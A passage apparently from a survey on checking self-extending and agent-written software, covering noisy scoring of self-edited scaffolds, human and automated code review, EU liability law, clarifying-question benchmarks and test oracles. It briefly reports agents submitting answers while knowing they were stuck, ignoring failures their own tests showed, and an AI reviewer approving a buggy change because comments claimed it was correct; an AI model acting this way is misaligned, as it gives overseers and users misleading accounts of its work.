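Changes to an agent's own scaffold are even harder to prove useful. A new prompt is meant to help the agent solve more tasks, but nobody can predict a language model's behaviour precisely enough to prove that the prompt will help. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore keep Schmidhuber's idea of self-rewriting but replace the proof with scores on sample tasks.

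*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor in which agents edit their own scaffolds after comparing successful and failed attempts. The method raised a small open model's score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, from 50.8% to 93.3%. Luck cannot explain so large a gain, and the new scaffold also worked well with a different model. Smaller gains, however, could easily be due to luck.

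Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, and the system scores it on 60 of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the system then tries 20 changes that make no difference and scores each on its own random set of 60 tasks. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 62%. If the system keeps that change, the agent will appear to have improved by about 12 points, even though the change had no effect.

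The system can also accept harmful changes. If a change lowers the true success rate by three percentage points and the system scores the old and new versions on separate sets of 60 tasks, the new version will still score higher about a third of the time.

Statisticians have several ways to reduce this problem, the simplest of which is to score the winner again on tasks that were not used to choose it. In the example, the winner's score would then usually fall back to around 50%. As with StrongDM's scenarios, the tasks lose their value with reuse, so each check needs new ones.

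The system could also require stronger evidence as it tries more changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false success by the number of changes tried. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 20 changes, the system would accept a change only if the chance of getting its score by luck was 0.25% or less. On 60 tasks, a change would have to score about 18 percentage points above the old rate, even if that rate were known exactly, so the system would also reject most real improvements.

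The system can also run both versions on the same tasks, so that neither wins by getting easier ones, and compare them only on the tasks where their results differ.

Liu and colleagues' system tests promising agents more. It estimates a range of plausible success rates for each agent, draws a random value from each range and gives the next task to the agent with the highest value. An agent that was lucky at first will tend to get more tasks, which should bring its score closer to its true success rate. This makes better use of a limited number of tests, but does not determine how much evidence is enough to keep a change.

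Larger samples help with every method, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The system would have to run each version on about 800 separate tasks for a real gain of five points to equal two standard errors.

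## The case for human approval of every change

Proofs and tests cover only the properties that somebody thought to state. People who want a human to approve every change expect a good reviewer to notice other problems. A reviewer reading the expense recorder's code might remember that its user travels a lot and ask about currencies, which neither the request nor any test mentions.

They also want somebody to understand the code before it breaks. When Horthy's company's site went down, nobody did, and he had to search through three months of unread code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM's no-review rule, treats this lack of understanding as the greatest risk. It accepts that agents may write better code than people, but argues that when the code fails, "nobody will know why", because the engineers will have stopped reading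 code years earlier and lost the skill.

The commentary also argues that a test is useful because the person who writes it makes different assumptions and mistakes from whoever wrote the code. At StrongDM one language model writes the code and another judges it, so both may overlook the same thing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives some small-scale support for this worry. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every review. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular business and the reviewers had no specification, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even with models from several companies. No people took part, so we don't know whether an experienced employee would have done better.

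Yang and colleagues reach a similar view from their study of 1,000 bugs. They would let software go live without human review only if the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. For more consequential changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision.

### Who requires a human signature

Some large open-source projects already require a person to review AI-generated code. The Linux kernel's guidelines forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, because only a person can make that legal statement. Whoever submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. LLVM, a compiler-tools project, requires contributors to read what an agent has written before asking anyone else to look at it, mainly so that volunteers don't have to do the checking that contributors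 skipped. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

Amazon's requirements are less clear. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times obtained an internal email about the poor availability of Amazon's shopping site, and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

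Fortune (2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the document for the managers' meeting about the incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the later version. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting an early guess. If Amazon's account is accurate, a code reviewer could not have prevented the one AI-related incident, because the error was in the advice.

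The Stack reports that a senior employee at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputes part of this account. The blog Last Week in AWS describes the proposed remedy as mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, and points out that this requires the engineers Amazon has been laying off.

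### Did AI-written code cause the outages?

A cluster of outages in November 2026 also prompted suspicion of AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked two of them, at the National Security Agency and at several large banks, to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding vulnerabilities quickly, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could take advantage. AI contributed to the rush, but nobody has shown that it wrote the faulty patches.

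Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, so it was not short of people. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, a hurried approval adds little protection, whoever wrote the patch.

Surveys link incidents to AI code more directly, but many come from companies that sell a remedy. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% said their organization had suffered an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey gives no comparable figure for human-written code. A large company that uses agents heavily would probably have at least one such incident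 in six months even if agents made fewer mistakes than people. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their engineers fully understand it, which bears more closely on human approval.

### Who is liable for code that nobody read

An access-control program might let a dismissed employee into the payroll folder because of a fault in a function that no person ever saw. The blame could fall on the engineers who designed the software factory, the company whose model wrote the function, or the company that sold the product. Stanford Law School finds no clear answer, because existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. Sellers also still use the "as is" disclaimers they wrote for human-made software. If a customer asks how the vendor checked the code, the vendor may say that the code's satisfaction score exceeded a threshold,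 but no industry standard defines a sufficient score.

European law is clearer about some kinds of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The seller therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody read the code or that a reviewer approved it. A contract cannot exclude this liability, which also covers defects introduced by later updates under the manufacturer's control. Functions that agents add after the sale may be covered too, though no court has yet ruled on this.

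The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the bill-splitter's missing cent would still fall under ordinary contract law. It also exempts free software that people develop outside any business. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that could only produce code nobody had read would probably struggle to defend itself even if it cooperated fully.

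The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products, including software, to assess security risks, test and review security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The Act lists software for managing privileged access, which is StrongDM's field, among the important products that face stricter assessment.

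Neither law requires a person to read every change, but both make a company responsible, much as a carmaker is responsible for brakes it bought from a supplier. A human approver may be able to explain the decision and repair the code, but only if they had the time and knowledge to understand it. If they didn't, their approval only determines who is blamed.

### How many defects reviewers find

Careful reading can find many defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that formal inspections of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests. Those inspections were much more elaborate than today's reviews, in which one or two colleagues usually read a change when they have time. Monperrus lists six stages, from planning to follow-up, in the inspection method that IBM's Michael Fagan published in 1976.

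*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 72 reviews in which 29 developers looked for problems planted in small programs. The researchers asked each developer to review one program alone and another with the help of a review written by GPT-4. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems either way, although GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% on average. When they had GPT-4's review, they kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found hardly any planted problems that it had missed.

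GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would give reviewers a better start, but people may well rely on it in the same way. To estimate how many bugs human reviewers and an agent would catch together, Yang and colleagues combined reviews done separately. If the human reviewers read the agent's comments first, the reviews are no longer independent, and together they could catch fewer bugs. A team can avoid this by having people read the code before the agent's comments.

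What reviewers catch also depends on what they look for. In an experiment described in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed a common and easily detected vulnerability, while many others found it once they knew there was one. A reviewer who checks only that a weather function works may not notice if it also sends the user's location elsewhere.

People slow down when they think a machine wrote the code they are reviewing. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. However, their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which the researchers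 take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The study did not count how many faults each person found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Human review is easier to defend if people reject code for good reasons that tests miss. METR (2026) examined this by asking four active maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. In the main comparison, every patch had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

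The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an acceptance rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. The agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions rather than test results.

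Some of the rejections were about style or project standards. In other cases the patch passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. These failures are strong examples of a person noticing what no test had checked. Style also matters in software that agents will keep extending, though it hardly matters in a function that someone uses once.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

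The 68% figure also shows that approval depends partly on who reviews a change, which is a reason not to rely on a single approver. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, although someone on the same project had approved each of them before. The conditions explain only part of this, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. Many of the rejections must also have been close decisions, because the maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

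### How often people review agents' changes

Requiring people to approve changes does not ensure that they examine them. Findings from public projects differ on how often people review agents' changes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 pull requests from popular projects and found that only 1,249, or 11%, had no comment from a person. However, a comment is not the same as a formal review, and may be only a word of thanks.

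Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. The improvement depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' code gets less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

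Approval rates also differ widely between projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. In the crewAI project, reviewers approved 31 of 283 agent changes and 205 of 284 human ones. Airbyte showed the opposite pattern, with approval for 72 of 169 agent changes and 17 of 162 human ones, because human developers there usually merged their own work without approval. Across the whole comparison, projects merged 61% of the human changes that nobody else had approved, but 12% of the unapproved agent changes. Many projects therefore already hold agents to a stricter rule than their own developers.

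Changes made after a merge are harder to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct a mistake. Less frequent changes could mean that the code is better, or that developers are reluctant to change it.

### How much a person can read

The practical objection to approving every change is that people read code slowly. Dr. Dobb's reports that in a large study at Cisco, engineers did best when they inspected about 300 lines an hour or fewer, and their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. If a team's agents write 10,000 lines a day, reading them all takes about 33 hours at 300 lines an hour, or 25 hours at 400. If each reviewer can manage four good hours a day, the slower rate requires eight or nine people who do little else.

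Reading faster does not solve the problem. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites inspection data in which reviewers found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. Each of these works out to about six errors an hour, so the fastest reviewers covered five times as much code as the slowest but found hardly any more errors in the same time.

By this measure, the three engineers who started OpenAI's million-line project would each have had to read for more than seven hours a day. One person working full time would need more than four months to read the Rust code that the Genesis agents wrote for their compiler in about five days.

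A self-extending program usually adds little code at a time. At 300 lines an hour, a developer could read a 50-line weather function in ten minutes. But no developer is present when the user asks for the function. If the program waits for one, the user may not get her answer until the next day. If it asks the user instead, she would be approving code she cannot read. She can still judge a plain description of the function or try it on an example, which might reveal that the program misunderstood her. But she would be unlikely to discover that the function sends her location to an advertiser.

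### Reading only the risky changes

At Meta, the owner of Facebook, automatic systems approve low-risk changes and people review the rest. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the typical change roughly doubled in length. Agents accounted for most of the growth, and people were reviewing fewer changes within 24 hours.

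Each agent-written change normally has to pass several checks before it can skip human review. The first rules out certain code, such as code subject to US financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. The change must rank in the safest half if it comes from an agent following an approved set of instructions with a clean 60-day record, and in the safest fifth if it comes from any other AI source. Finally, a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that everything in it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Approved changes go live after a delay, during which a person can still stop them.

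The system has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Compared with other changes, those it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate. Experts examined every incident and, judging from Adams and colleagues' brief description, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These results are encouraging, but Meta chose the changes because they looked safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at less than half of it, a thirteenfold difference before accounting for any difference in review. The results therefore show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, but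 not that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues also give no separate incident rate for the changes that qualified only after Meta relaxed its limit from the safest quarter to the safest half.

The time savings are similarly uncertain. Adams and colleagues report that automatic review cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.

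An automatic reviewer that decides which changes people see must be hard to mislead. Yang and colleagues describe a bug in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, that every model approved because a code comment and the change description both said the code behaved correctly. They also found that agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bugs that weren't visible in the altered lines. A change's size and mix of file types are easy to measure, so a team can use them to decide which changes a person should read. Risky changes still need both human and automatic reviewers, because the human reviewers did comparatively well on code that would be hard to maintain but comparatively badly on severe bugs.

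Yang and colleagues' best agent cost about $3 and took ten minutes per review, so most companies can afford to have an agent review every change. Such a review is less obviously worthwhile for a function that answers one question about the weather.

Meta's approach also works best for routine jobs. Its agents remove unused code, tidy existing code and move programs to newer libraries, often thousands of times, so each set of instructions builds a track record. The Netflix viewer's new feature has no track record, and it adds behaviour rather than tidying code. A self-extending program could instead keep a track record for each kind of function, such as those that fetch public data and only display it. People would still need to review the early examples of each kind and notice when a request that looks familiar is actually new.

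## Does the system build what the user meant?

Tests, proofs and code review all come after the program has interpreted the request. If it misinterpreted the request, the new code can pass every check and still be useless to the user.

### Reuse, change, write or ask

A self-extending program can respond to a request by running a function it already has, changing one, writing a new one or asking the user what they mean. SelfEvolve's dispatcher only runs existing functions or writes new ones. Fahim and colleagues leave to future work both asking clarifying questions and checking that the user is happy with how a new function behaves.

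Even when the program runs an existing function, it may pick the wrong one. Suppose a user asks what her trip to London cost, and the program finds a function that totals expenses by month. The trip was in May, so the program reports her total for May, which includes her rent. SelfEvolve would not catch this mistake, because it tests only newly written code.

Changing a function for one user can make it wrong for another. If a user wants a bill-splitting function to add a 10% tip and the program edits a shared copy, the function will also add a tip when her flatmate next splits an electricity bill.

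When the program writes new code, the usual error is an unstated guess about what the user meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A model typically keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4.

People can miss such a guess even when the agent puts it in writing. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) imagine a programmer who asks for access rules on a conference website. The agent's long plan hides the reviewers' names from the authors, but not the authors' names from the reviewers. The programmer wanted both hidden, but he approves the plan without noticing that the agent has made a choice.

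Requests can also contradict each other. Suppose a user tells the expense recorder in March to leave out anything her employer repays, then asks in December for everything she spent that year. Only she knows whether the second request cancels the first. The program can detect the conflict only if it keeps old requests alongside the functions it wrote for them.

Conflicts between users are harder to settle. Suppose a couple share an account, and one partner asks the program to hide birthday presents from the other, who asks for a list of every payment. Separate functions would solve a disagreement about how to display the list, but not one about who may see the records. Asking the second partner would also give away the secret. The program needs a rule, set in advance, on whether one user may hide shared records from another, and the fixed core is a natural place for it.

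### What a short request leaves open

The request that Fahim and colleagues use to illustrate self-extension, "show me what people in my city are watching", leaves at least four things open:

| Left open | Possible readings | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The area | The city in her billing address, the city she is in tonight, or the whole metropolitan area | The viewer |
| The period | Right now, this evening or the past week | The viewer |
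| "Watching" | Started, watched for ten minutes or finished | The viewer |
| Whose data | Everyone's, adults' only, or only that of people who agreed | The company, within privacy law |

If the program picks the wrong period, the viewer can ask again, but a wrong decision about data may do lasting harm. In a small town, the list could reveal what one household watched, and the neighbours would still know after the function was deleted. The viewer cannot consent on her neighbours' behalf, so the program should not ask her to make that decision.

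### How often agents notice a gap and ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that models could usually solve and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing facts, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of gaps it asked about, and the share of its questions that were about a gap.

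| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
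| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The results are so low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four only 14% of the time. Its chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts is 36%, close to its actual score on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, whereas agents are more likely to guess correctly on everyday requests.

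Noticing a gap and asking about it were separate skills. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one broad class of its failures, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a small open model by rewarding useful questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained this way only on database tasks also improved on software tasks.

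Many gaps in a request become visible only after the work has started. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read the task alone. A dispatcher that sees only the request and a list of functions has a similar limitation, so the generator also needs a way to ask questions.

Asking clarifying questions helps a great deal when agents do it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents were told to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap between working without asking and having the full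 requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Those gains are probably larger than a self-extending program would get. The tests in SWE-Clar expected particular commands and file formats that an agent could hardly guess, and some of the benefit came from learning these. Such details matter less in a self-extending program, because a viewer who wants a list on her screen does not care what the function is called.

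Even after the simulated client had fully explained a requirement, the nine models in the main experiment described it wrongly in 3–6% of cases. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs.

Users of a self-extending program may also be less helpful than that client. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulated three kinds of user, based on records of real programming sessions: experts who answer precisely, people who stay vague and people who change their minds. With experts, about 45% of the models' questions clarified at least one requirement. The share fell to 18% with vague users and 21% with those who changed their minds. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds of questions with an expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user. Few people asking for a film list would tolerate that many.

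Chen and colleagues also found that when nobody is available to answer questions, it helps to have the model write out detailed requirements before coding. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of website projects from 0.27 to 0.38, while asking questions first raised it to 0.66. The three approaches ranked the same way on games and small apps. A self-extending program could therefore write down how it interprets every request, which would also give the user something to correct.

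### When a question is worth asking

A program should ask when a wrong guess would, on average, cost the user more than the question:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose answering a question takes the viewer 10 seconds. If the program instead guesses that she means the past week, it has a 30% chance of being wrong, and she would need 20 seconds to correct it. Guessing would take up 6 seconds of her time on average, so the program should guess and put "past week" in the heading. Now suppose a user asks it to delete her old expenses. The program estimates a 98% chance that "old" means before this year, but if that is wrong, she will spend five hours re-entering records. Guessing would take up 6 minutes of her time on average, so the program should ask.

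The rule assumes that the user's answer always prevents a wrong guess. If a question prevents only half of the wrong guesses, its benefit is half as large. When a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess wastes one minute, a question that always worked would save 18 seconds on average and be worth asking, but one that worked half the time would save 9 seconds, less than the time it takes to ask and answer.

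The chance of a wrong guess is the hardest of these numbers for a model to estimate. A model that has thought of only one reading will put the chance near zero, even if there are many others. Sampling several programs does not help if they all share a misreading. The system also gets little feedback, since many people who receive the wrong thing simply give up.

Researchers have tried to find the important questions by running code. ClarifyGPT (2024), an early method, sampled several programs for the same request and asked questions if the programs behaved differently. But programs can also differ because one has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by starting from the question. The method generates possible questions, drops those that the request already answers, and writes two plausible answers to each of the rest. It then writes three programs for each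 answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. The method keeps a question if its two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

On short programming problems with known gaps, four models that were simply allowed to ask questions asked between 14% and 32% of the necessary ones. Fang and colleagues' method raised the average from 19% to 38%, and 45% of the questions it asked were necessary. ClarifyGPT asked 28% of the necessary questions, but only 17% of the questions it asked were necessary.

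Some differences in behaviour are too minor to ask the user about, though. The bill-splitter's output depends on whether the first or the last person pays the extra cent, so this method could keep that question, even though few users would want to answer it. The program still has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

The harm an error would do is often easier to judge than the chance of making one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents get explicit approval for any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. It also recommends that they ask when a case goes beyond the guidance people have given them. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 should ask about its first refund over $1,000.

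Users also have to be able to answer the system's questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that good questions are about things a user can observe. For example, a user can read out the web address in an error message but cannot explain which internal error-handling step failed. The researchers trained a small model to ask for useful information that users are likely to know. A coding agent solved as many problems with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

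When a user asks for a repair, *RealSWE* (2026) suggests first finding out what should happen instead. For a new feature, it suggests first finding out why the user wants it. If the Netflix viewer says she wants something to talk about at work, the program can infer that she means programmes that people finished in the past week.

### Confirming a request with examples

Many people find it easier to judge an example than to describe a rule. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, asks users to judge examples. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), it generates several candidate programs and a set of tests, runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test it ranks highest. The user says whether the result is what they want, and TiCoder drops the candidates that don't match the answer. In another version, the user types the correct output.

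In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder first shows that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], and the user approves. It then shows that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. She rejects this because she wants each shared number only once, which clarifies her request without anyone having to explain the difference between a set and a list with repeats.

This takes little of the user's time. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that TiCoder needed fewer than two interactions on average to find a test that matched the user's intent. Lahiri reports that in a later study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

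An approved example also gives the validator an expected output that did not come from the model. If the user sees 100.00 split into three shares of 33.33 and points out that a cent is missing, her correction becomes a test that the three faulty bill-splitters fail. The program can keep that test and rerun it after later changes.

The method depends on choosing the right example. She would have learned nothing from a bill that divides evenly. It helps to choose inputs for which the candidates give different outputs, but only if at least one candidate does what she meant. Some outputs are also hard to judge. The viewer cannot tell from a list of ten programmes whether it covers her city or the whole county, so the software would have to label the list or show both versions.

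Kasibatla and colleagues' system, Aporia, asks a programmer yes-or-no questions about decisions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, instead of asking about single outputs. It turns each answer into a set of tests, and the programmer can reopen any decision later. In a study of 14 programmers, their understanding of the finished code was more accurate with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. In earlier trials, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so Aporia shows five at a time. Nobody has yet shown that people who cannot program would do as well with either system.

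### Needs that nobody stated

Sometimes users cannot say what is missing because they do not know. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But according to the logs, a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner would not help, because he has not read the logs.

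Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Agents could have worked out about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

In practice, agents seldom build what the user meant when the instruction leaves requirements out. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all of which an agent could discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five. Eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks at the first attempt when every requirement was written down, but between 3% and 28% when they had only the opening instruction.

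Complaints from a simulated user helped, but after four attempts the models had still completed only 23–63%. In the attempt after a complaint, they fixed 37–59% of the problems the user had reported and rarely fixed anything the user had not yet mentioned. In 21 of 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never acted on it.

Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, go further and let an agent choose new goals. They placed it in a simulated world that it shared with other agents. It started with a written description of its surroundings and a few basic commands, but no goals. When the agent perceived something that its current knowledge and goals could not handle, a separate module used a language model to propose a new goal and write code to pursue it. The agent then tried the code in the simulation, kept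 behaviours that worked and discarded the rest.

The agent found workable goals, but it had trouble carrying over what it had learned and became less reliable as its surroundings grew more complex. Robol and Giorgini give no success rates in their short paper, so it is hard to judge how serious either problem was. Working code is enough in a simulation, but a self-extending program would need a different test of success, because a feature can run perfectly and still be one that nobody wants.

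In *Self-improving software is inevitable*, Tane (2026) proposes looking for unstated needs in the data that software already produces. Error logs, recordings of user sessions, support tickets and reviews contain evidence of what is wrong, but people still have to read them and tell an agent what to fix. Tane wants the software to read this material itself, decide what to change, release the change and check whether it worked. He argues that automatic alerts are not enough because someone must think of a problem before setting up an alert for it, so an agent that investigates only alerts will just get very fast at fixing problems people already knew how to find.

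Tane has spent most of the past decade building monitoring tools, so he knows the data well, but he offers no trial of the full loop. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that access to the data is only part of the difficulty, because their agents often had the evidence and did not use it. The data may also reveal a problem without revealing what people want. If viewers stop opening the new list, it may cover the wrong area or load too slowly, or they may have lost interest. A program could show a few of them a list for a smaller area and ask whether that is what they wanted.

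## Can machine-written tests tell right code from wrong?

A program that interprets a request correctly still has to check that its code works. For the bill-splitter, a few lines of code can generate ten thousand test bills and group sizes in a second. Working out what each person owes is harder, because that is what the new function is supposed to do. Researchers call the difficulty of determining the correct output for a test the oracle problem.

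Older test generators run the code and record its output as the expected result. Such a test can reveal a later change in behaviour, but not a mistake that was there from the start. If the first version of a bill-splitter divides 100.00 into three shares of 33.33, losing a cent, the test will expect the same shares from every later version. A language model can in principle do better, because it can read the request and work out the correct answer itself.

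### Good inputs, wrong answers

When a model writes a faulty test, the input is usually valid but the expected output is wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the descriptions in seven sets of programming problems, then sorted the faulty tests by hand. On six of the sets, between 80% and 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. On the seventh set, no faulty test had an invalid input.

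GPT-4.1-mini, a somewhat larger model, gave the right output for about 80% of the inputs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 46% on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, and about 20% on a set called ULT. Even at 80%, errors add up across a test suite. Each problem had 20 inputs, and the model got all 20 right on only 27% of the HumanEval problems. A validator that required every test to pass would have rejected correct code on the other 73%.

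Nexus, the system that Huang, Du and colleagues built, improves these expected outputs in two stages. First, four agents criticize each output in different ways. One, for instance, compares it with the description, while another works through a likely algorithm step by step. Nexus then writes a trial program, runs the tests on it and revises any test that fails. Accuracy rose to about 94% on HumanEval and 57% on LiveCodeBench, but only to 23% on ULT.

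A model also writes the trial program, so the program may contain the mistake that the tests should catch. If the program loses a cent, a correct test fails, and the system may wrongly change the test. Overall, the revisions still did more good than harm. On one set, they raised accuracy from 55% to 73% without the four critics.

### Why it matters whether mistakes are independent

Suppose a model writes a wrong program for 20% of requests, and its test for the input that would expose the error is also wrong 20% of the time. If the two mistakes are independent, the program and the test are both wrong for only 4% of requests, and the program may still fail the test because the two wrong answers can differ. If the same misunderstanding causes both mistakes, every wrong program passes, so the test misses errors in 20% of requests.

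Even with independence, a failed test gives the generator no reason to suspect the code more than the test. For 16% of requests only the program is wrong, and for another 16% only the test is wrong.

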